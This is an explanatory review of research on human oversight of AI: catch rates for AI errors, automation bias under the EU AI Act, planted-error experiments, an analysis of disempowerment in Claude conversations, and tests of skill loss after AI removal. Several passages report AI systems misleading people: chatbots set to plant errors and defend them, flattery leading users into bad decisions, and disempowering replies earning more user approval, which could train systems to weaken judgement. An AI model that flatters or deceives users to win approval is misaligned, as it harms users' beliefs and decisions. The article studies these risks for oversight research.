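In one set of household tasks, people were more cautious than Sonnet. They correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused one that people accepted. The extra caution is useful if an accident is worse than an unnecessary refusal.

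These results also bear on whether a second model could replace the human check. Picking the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or Gemini gave it would have scored 74.9% on the held-out test questions. Doing the same with either model and the committee would have scored at least 78.1%. The two models tended to fail on the same questions. People were less accurate than Sonnet overall, but they corrected more of its errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

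The 78.0% is an upper limit that no known method reliably reaches. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, and on average even the best rule was no more accurate than the better of the two alone. They also chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that both the people and the AI would make mistakes. An AI that was right 95% of the time would leave much less for people to correct.

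### Help from the AI can lower the catch rate

Shi and colleagues also tested two ways of helping the raters. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale but no indication of how confident the model was. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table compares committees with and without this help. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

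| Committee | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (catch rate) | Accuracy when the AI was right | Perfect chooser between committee and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | about 76% | 78.0% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | about 84% | about 72% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | about 78% | 76.6% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% | about 89% | about 71% |

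Overall accuracy moved by two points at most, while the catch rate fell by about 15 points with either kind of help. The committees had become more like the AI, so they were less useful as a check on it. A developer who looked only at the first column would miss this and conclude that the help made little difference.

The candidate answers were meant to help raters consider alternatives. But on the deception questions, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was correct, raters who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11% of the time. The smaller questions often left people little to do. For questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of them.

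One deception question was about a trading program that bought shares after insider tips and then reported to its manager. The report mentioned the tips, so the correct answer was that it was not deceptive, and all three unaided raters said so. All three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates called it deceptive, as Sonnet did. They were less confident than the unaided raters, so they seem to have had doubts and followed the AI anyway. (The researchers picked this example because the help had misled everyone, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.)

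The comparison is observational. The researchers ran the versions as separate studies over the summer of 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people to versions at random. Differences between the groups may therefore explain some of the gap. Carelessness alone probably doesn't explain it, because careless raters would also have done worse on the questions the AI got right, and the raters with help did better on those.

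A second complication is web search. The table sorts questions by whether each model was right when it answered alone, and on the factual and cultural questions the model could search the web. The versions that helped the raters could not, so some raters may have followed advice that differed from the answer in the comparison. On one factual dataset, Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy by 26 points. The difference in search access makes the size of the fall uncertain, though the catch rate on the deception and robot questions doesn't depend on search. With detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, for example, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the candidate answers and to 84.9% with the smaller questions.

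*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found no such fall. Participants saw a model's two most likely answers to the questions where its confidence was lowest, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were correct and 5.3 points where they were wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Together, the studies give good evidence that such help mostly leads people to adopt correct answers. The evidence that it makes them worse at catching errors is more tentative.

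### Experiments with people and AI together

For most tasks, researchers know whether people do better with AI than without it, but not whether people with AI do better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

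The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That fits the bird results well, but it would be a problem for supervision, because supervisors are most needed where they know less than the system.

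Those experiments mostly predate chatbots, and the loss may have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappears in newer work. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

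The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experiments didn't measure the AI's performance on its own. Removing eight outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers' checks were small. Still, two analyses of nearly separate sets of studies reached the same conclusion, which makes that conclusion hard to attribute to the weaknesses of older systems.

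The design of the experiments may explain part of the loss. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 questions in which participants never learned the right answers. Only ten papers included any feedback, and human–AI combinations did somewhat better in those. No study varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between the studies could explain the better results. Still, feedback could plausibly help, because people who never learn which answers were wrong have little chance to learn when to doubt the AI.

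Asking people for their own judgement first doesn't necessarily help catch more of the AI's errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) collected human and AI answers independently and had a second person settle any disagreement. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but almost entirely because the second person tended to confirm the AI's answer when it was right. The method filtered out no more of the AI's errors than giving advice did.

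### When a human check stops helping

The net effect of human review depends on how many AI errors there are to correct and how many right answers there are to override by mistake. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 questions right. A reviewer catches 60% of its 50 errors and supplies the right answer each time, which adds 30 correct answers. If she never overrides a right answer, accuracy rises from 95% to 98%. But 30 false overrides, about 3.2% of the AI's right answers, would cancel the gain. If she overrides 5% of the right answers, accuracy drops to about 93%, which is lower than the AI's accuracy without her.

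In general, if the AI's accuracy is a and the reviewer's catch rate is c, the check lowers accuracy once the false override rate exceeds

c × (1 − a) / a

| AI's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 answers | Break-even false override rate if she catches 60% | Break-even rate if she catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 25.7% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 50 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

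People in experiments are far from the lower rows of the table. Shi and colleagues' unaided committees were wrong on about 24% of the questions Sonnet got right, and committees with the AI's help were still wrong on 11% or more. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study had a catch rate of 45.5% and a false override rate of 17.7%. At those rates, their review would reduce the accuracy of a 95% accurate system to about 80%. This exaggerates the danger, since radiologists would presumably override a better system less often, but they would have to override it far less often to avoid lowering its accuracy.

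The table also holds the catch rate constant as the AI improves, which is an optimistic assumption. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, points to evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

The calculation changes if the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, the 3.2% becomes about 32%. Missing an error is often much more harmful when rejecting a right answer only causes a delay. For example, a bank clerk who delays a genuine payment for an hour does little harm compared with one who lets a fraudulent payment through. This doesn't apply when rejecting the right answer means giving a patient the wrong treatment.

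An organization needs to know its reviewers' rates to apply any of this, but the catch rate is hard to measure in ordinary work because errors are rare. A 95% accurate AI makes about 50 errors in 1,000 answers. If reviewers catch 60% of those, the measured catch rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Researchers therefore often use a planted-error test, such as the mammogram study, in which they make the AI give known wrong answers and see who accepts them.

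Planted errors are usually much more common than real ones. An employer could get a more realistic measure of how often people catch errors by planting, say, one among every 100 real answers and intercepting it before it did any harm. Getting a precise rate this way would take months.

### Which arguments for human judgement survive

The argument that somebody has to notice the errors is weakened most. It gives little support to having a person approve or override every answer from an AI that is clearly better than she is, unless missed errors are much worse than false overrides. The argument still holds where people are better than the AI at some recognizable kind of case. People were better than Sonnet on unsafe household tasks, and they will probably keep their advantage longer on questions about what the user actually wanted.

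The argument for supervising and correcting AI still holds, because a supervisor can be useful without improving each answer. An auditor who reads 200 of a lender's 10,000 automated decisions might discover that the system mishandles applicants with foreign income records. She could report the fault to the developers without overriding anything, even if she would have decided the 10,000 applications worse than the system did. A check that does slight harm when the AI is working normally may also become valuable when it malfunctions. If the AI's accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, the same reviewer can wrongly override about eight times as large a share of its right answers before she does net harm.

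But supervisors need a catch rate well above zero, and they must be able to tell a wrong answer from a right one without following the AI. The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% is therefore more worrying for supervisors than for ordinary users. Shi and colleagues warn that if AI help leads people to repeat a model's errors, developers who train models on human feedback may reward those errors.

The value of deciding for oneself doesn't depend on accuracy, and neither does the worry that people will lose influence if machines do everything. But these arguments do little to justify a human check on a medical scan, since a patient is unlikely to accept a worse reading so that her radiologist can exercise his judgement.

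### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers (the companies that develop these systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

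So the provision on automation bias is about awareness. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors people catch, so a provider might argue that a clear warning and some training are enough. But some of the raters doubted the AI's verdict on the trading program and adopted it anyway, which suggests that awareness won't always help. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and that its legislative history doesn't explain why. They also argue that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers, the organizations that use the systems. For example, a provider can't control how many cases a hospital gives each doctor per hour.

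Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 16% get past both, compared with 40% for one reviewer. The benefit is smaller if the same misleading resemblance fools both. Governments may drop the two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm, if they consider the rule disproportionate.

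None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, it is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before their starting date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

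## Measuring reliance in open-ended conversation

Switch fraction, weight of advice and related measures assume that a person gives a first answer, receives one piece of advice, and then gives a final answer that researchers can mark right or wrong. A conversation with a chatbot may include none of these. Suppose a woman spends half an hour asking a chatbot whether to take a job in another city. She starts out undecided, so she has no first answer. The chatbot argues for both options before mildly recommending the move, and some of what it tells her about rents is out of date. Researchers cannot mark her final choice right or wrong, because it depends on what she wants.

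Ibrahim and colleagues describe several problems with measuring reliance in open-ended conversation. A chatbot's influence builds up over many exchanges and includes the way it frames a question, so researchers can't easily identify the message that changed someone's mind. Its answers are often partly right, and people may accept one fact or the general direction while rejecting the rest. It isn't obvious whether someone who accepts a chatbot's argument but not its recommendation has relied on it. And because people use the same system for coding, history homework and marriage advice, what counts as a good answer changes from one conversation to the next.

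### What researchers could record instead

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to help her recover a deposit. The law gives her landlord 30 days to pay, but the chatbot gets this wrong and drafts the sentence "Please return my deposit of £900 within 14 days." Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several things researchers could record about what she does next.

One measure is edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one text into another. Counted in words and divided by the length of the longer text, it ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means that she copied the sentence unchanged. If she looks up the law and changes 14 to 30, she changes one word in nine, so the distance is 0.11. If she writes "I expect the £900 back in 14 days" instead, the distance is 0.78. By this measure, she relies far more on the chatbot when she corrects its error than when she repeats the error in her own words.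 Edit distance could be useful for studying whether people's writing is becoming more alike, but it doesn't reliably show whether they accept false claims.

Splitting the reply into separate claims would help. A list of the claims the tenant accepted would show that she kept both the amount and the deadline in her own version of the sentence. But someone has to identify the claims and determine which are false, which takes a lot of work for a long conversation.

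Researchers could also track reliance from one exchange to the next. The tenant might at first plan to ask politely for half the money, then want to threaten to sue five exchanges later. A record of her position after each reply would show when it changed and whether her later positions stayed close to an early suggestion. It wouldn't prove that the chatbot changed her mind, since people also change their minds by thinking. For that, researchers would need to compare her with tenants who spent the same time on the problem alone.

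Checking is easier to observe than reliance, for example when someone opens a source. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that someone who relies heavily on an AI and rarely checks it may be overrelying even if the usual measures show no problem. How much checking is enough depends on how accurate the system is. Checking one answer in 20 may be more than a nearly perfect system needs, but it would be too little for a bad one.

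One proposed measure, the calibration curve, compares how often people rely on an AI with how often it is correct. Suppose people follow a chatbot on 90% of history questions, where it is right 95% of the time, and on 88% of legal questions, where it is right 60% of the time. Human compatibility first requires that people's reliance vary with the AI's quality, and here it hardly does. Researchers can draw such a curve only for questions with known answers.

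### Judging reliance by how things turn out

For questions without a known answer, Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking at outcomes, sometimes days or weeks later, such as whether a tenant got her money. Under their definition, people overrely if they rely on the AI and don't achieve the outcome they wanted. They underrely if they don't rely on the AI and fail, when only relying on it would have succeeded.

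Like the count of accepted errors, this definition classifies sensible choices that turn out badly as overreliance. Suppose 100 tenants follow a chatbot's advice to send a formal letter, and 80 get their deposits back. If they had telephoned instead, 50 would have. Following the advice was clearly the better choice, but all 20 who failed count as overreliant.

The definition also requires researchers to establish that relying on the AI would have worked before calling someone underreliant, but not that doing without it would have worked before calling someone overreliant. Adding the second condition would improve the definition. If telephoning would have worked for half of the 20, only ten would still count as overreliant. But those ten also made the better choice given what they could have known, and researchers can't observe what would have happened to any one tenant if she had telephoned.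 The definition also requires researchers to know whether each person relied on the AI, and the difficulty of determining that is what made conversations hard to study.

Outcomes are more useful for comparing groups. If researchers randomly gave half of a large group of tenants access to the chatbot, comparing how many in each half recovered their deposits would show whether access helped, without anyone classifying individual tenants. For advice about relationships or careers, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring well-being and satisfaction with the decision. Satisfaction is a weak test, because someone led into a bad decision by a chatbot's flattery may be pleased with the decision, at least for a while.

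### Planting errors in everyday tasks

A planted-error test avoids some of these difficulties. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports one with tasks that resemble ordinary chatbot use. Its 77 participants, recruited from two universities, ranked 15 items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarized a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes per task and used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. The researchers instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, 11 errors about the article and 20 about Copenhagen, such as false admission prices, and to defend the errors if a participant challenged them.

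For the article and the trip, a participant's overreliance score was the share of the errors that remained in the finished work. For the ranking, it was how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers divided the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar windows, and looked for groups associated with high or low scores. Of 154 groups, 54 were consistent enough to keep, and 18 of those had clearly high or low scores.

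In the travel task, people who kept more errors tended to copy and paste without editing, five or six times a minute and often whole paragraphs at a time. People who kept fewer errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text. They were also more likely to read the task carefully before starting. In the ranking task, highly reliant participants switched between the chatbot and the form three or four times in ten seconds, while less reliant ones read the chatbot's answer and then completed the ranking by themselves.

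Follow-up questions are an imperfect sign of care. Nine participants in the ranking task paused, typed a question to the chatbot and then accepted its wrong answer. One participant reported, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." These people doubted the answer but checked it with the system that had made the error. Researchers who count checks should therefore separate questions to the same chatbot from searches elsewhere.

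These patterns are suggestive, but they aren't yet reliable enough to identify careless users. Each appeared in only one or two of the tasks, and the time limit may have caused some of the hasty pasting. Every window also carried the participant's score for the whole task, so the method can't show which moment was careless. Someone who wrote a very short summary could have kept few of the 11 errors without noticing any of them. Liu and colleagues say they don't have enough data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

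### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Chatbots nearly always offer an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether this changes people's willingness to admit when they don't know something. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian animation. They chose details that people seldom write about so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

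In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. The gap was smaller in the other experiments, partly because unaided people declined less often, only 17% of the time in the experiment that also asked how confident they were. In the three experiments that scored accuracy, participants with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. They answered more questions with the AI but got fewer right, so it must have replaced some correct answers as well as leading people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined. Average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

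Financial incentives helped a little. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. When the researchers reminded them of this before every question, people with the AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it. At those rates, people with the AI would have lost about 6 cents per question, and people without it about half a cent. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in many search engines, and participants declined about as rarely as when they had to ask for it.

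Marcoccia and colleagues used a bad AI so that nobody could explain the results as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants had no way of knowing how bad it was. Leading models often answered most of the same questions correctly, so someone used to those models could reasonably expect a good answer. The participants did overrely, since the AI wasn't good enough at the task to justify following it, but the experiments don't prove they were careless. The researchers also leave open whether people would stop declining to the same extent if the AI were usually right.

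### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran experiments in which the AI was right about half the time. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, rather than using it to support one's own reasoning. Their 1,372 participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

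In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without it, although half of its answers were wrong.

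The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, and unaided participants got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, and amounts to about 14 fewer correct answers in every 100. If the chatbot had no effect on people who didn't consult it, accuracy fell by roughly 27 points on the puzzles where they did, which is still a large effect.

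With a chatbot that was wrong half the time, participants solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than they solved without it, so the average score would not have shown the harm.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they had asked for, compared with 20.0% for participants without these incentives. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle without it. These participants received the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

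"Surrender" is an interpretation of these results, since Shaw and Nave recorded what people answered, not how they thought. A participant might have considered the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. The puzzles, like the film questions, each had one right answer, so neither set of experiments shows much about a half-hour conversation on whether to change jobs.

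### Studying real conversations

To find out how people use AI for their own problems, researchers have to look at real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. In the paper's framework, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Transcripts seldom show a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three forms.

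- Reality distortion is the potential for a conversation to give someone false beliefs. In a severe case, the AI confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information.
- Value judgement distortion becomes possible when people hand moral judgements to the AI. In a severe case, someone trusts only the AI's view of right and wrong.
- Action distortion becomes possible when people hand over actions that express their values. For example, some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner at every step and sent its messages word for word.

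One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest none, mild, moderate or severe for each form. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two forms had severe rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The combined rate of moderate and severe cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development.

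They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that seemed not to fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. Both figures are probably too low, since people may never return to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly.

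The researchers applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 interactions in which users had given Claude a thumbs up or thumbs down. The finding most relevant to alignment is that interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval was below average where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, but above average where they had adopted a false belief. Presumably people notice when they regret something but don't realize that a belief they hold is false.

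This supports the concern that systems trained on short-term approval may learn to weaken people's judgement. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people who leave feedback aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 artificial conversations. Selecting the replies it scored highest didn't change the rate of disempowering replies much, so the scores didn't simply reflect users' enthusiasm for such replies, but they didn't counteract it either.

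### What the rates leave out

The study is best read as a measure of how much people defer to an AI about their beliefs and personal lives, where there is seldom a correct answer to check against. Its low rates don't show that overreliance is rare. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, and a programmer who accepts insecure code without reading it has overrelied without giving up any moral judgement or personal decision. Conversely, someone who lets Claude decide whether to leave a partner may count as a severe case even if the advice was good.

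The severe rates are also sensitive to small errors. Claude's ratings were within one level of a person's rating over 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. If the classifier had wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. The comparison between relationships and software is more trustworthy, because only a great many errors could produce a gap that large.

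In the feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't determine whether Claude had changed, users had become more open about their troubles, or different people had started leaving feedback.

Outsiders can't check such results unless a company gives them access. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February 2026 with a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups received counts and descriptions of similar conversations, but not the conversations themselves. Anthropic removed or redacted 1.8% to 3.3% of each group's descriptions before sharing them. It could review the resulting papers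 for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the groups were free to publish unflattering findings.

The document includes a warning that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if researchers ask it to, and that its descriptions are sometimes based on the worst interpretation. The warning also applies to the earlier study, which used the same tool under a different name. Sharma and colleagues let Claude answer "none", so this affects their rates less than their vivid summaries of severe cases. The pilot also left out business customers, and each group received a separate random sample. Researchers could not follow the same user from month to month, as a study of growing dependence would need to do.

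### Simulated users

Developers can also test an assistant before anyone uses it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how 25 models replied to messages from imaginary users, which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had written. They define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future willfully by taking action, and chose six behaviours they think support it. The table shows what the imaginary user does in each test and the models' average score.

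| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | Leaves out information that the assistant needs | 24.2% |
| Avoids manipulating values | Holds an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Corrects misinformation | Includes one false statement in a paragraph full of facts | 39.6% |
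| Defers important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and intends to act on it | 39.2% |
| Encourages learning | Asks for help in working something out without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintains social boundaries | Asks the assistant to become, for example, a partner or a financial adviser | 33.0% |

Each behaviour has 500 tests. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded each reply by starting at ten points and deducting some for each fault. In one test, a student wants to understand why a statistic keeps falling as she adds variables to her analysis, but asks the assistant not to explain it directly. An assistant that gives her the complete answer loses seven points.

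Because every model gets the same messages, the scores are good for spotting changes between versions. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, and Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. A developer would want to know about a fall like that before release. The scores also show why a single total would mislead. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1% against 56.2% for Meta's. (The newest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, are several generations old.)

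The researchers checked the grader by having 468 people score 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while one person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. So o3 predicted the average opinion better than a typical person did, but people disagreed so much about what supports agency that the average is an unreliable standard. Other AI graders agreed with o3 more closely than people did, which could mean that they are all reliable or that they make the same mistakes.

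A model-graded score measures how the assistant behaves but doesn't show how people respond to it. An assistant could score perfectly on correcting misinformation and still have users who believe everything else it tells them. Reasonable people would also dispute some of the scoring rules. An assistant loses points for recommending a decision, even though a good friend might offer an opinion and leave the choice to the person who asked. It gains points for asking clarifying questions, though someone in a hurry may prefer a sensible guess. Each test also consists of a single message, whereas people usually come to depend on an assistant over many conversations. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as a target.

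Researchers could test whether the scores predict reliance by randomly assigning people to one of two versions of an assistant, one that scores high for encouraging learning and one that scores low, and planting the same errors in both. If people using the high-scoring version caught no more errors than the others, the score would be a poor guide to reliance.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what someone needs to know. A school that wants to learn whether pupils would accept an AI tutor's mistakes should plant errors among many correct answers and compare the results with those of pupils who work alone. Only this method measures the share of errors that pupils catch. It works for algebra and history dates but poorly for essays, where a weak argument may have no single correct replacement.

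Ratings of real conversations are better for finding out what pupils use the tutor for, including uses the school might never have thought to test, such as whether some pupils have begun asking it how to handle their friendships. The school could then make the experiment more realistic by planting errors in the tutor's answers to the kinds of question pupils actually ask.

Simulated users are most useful when the supplier updates the tutor. The school can run the same few hundred messages overnight and check whether the new version gives away answers that the old one withheld. A worse score would be a reason to repeat the planted-error test with pupils, though even a better score wouldn't replace that test.

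## Testing what people can do after the AI is taken away

A planted-error test would show the school how its pupils behave while the tutor is running, but not whether they are learning algebra. A pupil might spot every planted mistake because the tutor's worked steps remind her of the method, and still not know how to start a problem without them. To find out, the school has to run a removal test, which means taking the tutor away and comparing its pupils with similar pupils who never had it. Removal tests check whether people keep the abilities they want to keep.

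### How a removal test works

A full removal test has six steps, and each rules out some other explanation for the result.

1. Everyone takes a test without AI. This pretest shows whether the groups started out equal, and gives each person an earlier score to compare with later ones. Researchers can also use it to screen out people who can't do the task, before anyone can hide that by copying from the AI.
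2. The researchers decide at random who gets the AI. If people chose for themselves, those who found the work hard or dull might choose it more often, and they would probably do worse later with or without it.
3. Everyone does the same work for the same length of time. The people without AI (the control group) get tired and bored too, so tiredness can't explain a difference. They also show how much people improve through practice alone.
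4. The researchers remove the AI. Ideally the control group loses something at the same moment, such as a panel of notes, because a sudden change to the screen can put people off by itself.
5. Everyone takes the same new test without AI, and the researchers keep as many people as possible in the results. If weak participants drop out of only one group, the groups are no longer comparable.
6. Everyone takes another test days or months later, to tell a brief slump from a lasting change.

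A low final score can have several causes. Suppose two groups of trainee bookkeepers both score 60 out of 100 on the pretest, and a month later the control group scores 75.

| What happened in the AI group | Its score a month later | How researchers could tell |
|---|---|---|
| People missed practice | 68, better than before but behind the control group | The gap closes once they get the same practice |
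| People lost a skill | 50, worse than before | The score stays low after a rest, and when correct answers earn money |
| People withdrew effort | Could be either | They skip more questions and spend less time on each, and the gap shrinks when correct answers earn money |

People often use "deskilling" for all of these, but *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, reserves it for a skill that someone once had and lost through disuse. The differences matter because someone who has lost a skill has to practise it again, while someone who has stopped trying may only need a reason to try.

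### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised removal tests with 1,222 people in the United States. (This is a different Liu from the one who planted errors in the Copenhagen trip.) In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

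Uneven exclusions weaken this comparison. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That rule removed weak solvers from the control group, but weak solvers in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. The control group shrank from 163 to 120 (26%), while the AI group shrank from 191 to 185 (3%). If everyone excluded would have failed all three test problems, both groups would score about 55% with them included. This is the worst case, but it means the first experiment proves little by itself.

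Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 new people. This time they excluded people only for failing the attention check or a pretest of three easy fractions, and the two groups lost similar shares, 12% and 13%. The control group also had a panel of worked solutions, which was removed at the same time as the AI. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%. This six-point gap was smaller than the earlier 17 points but still larger than chance would easily produce. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could be chance, so the evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the evidence that it makes them do worse.

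The losses were concentrated among people who asked for answers. After the repeat experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, 27% had used it for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. The answer-seekers solved 65% of the test problems and the hint-seekers 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect who they were. That seems likely, because those who didn't use the assistant solved 89% of the problems even though they had practised alone, like the control group. They were presumably more able or more motivated to begin with. An easy three-question pretest, on which the groups looked alike, could have missed this difference.

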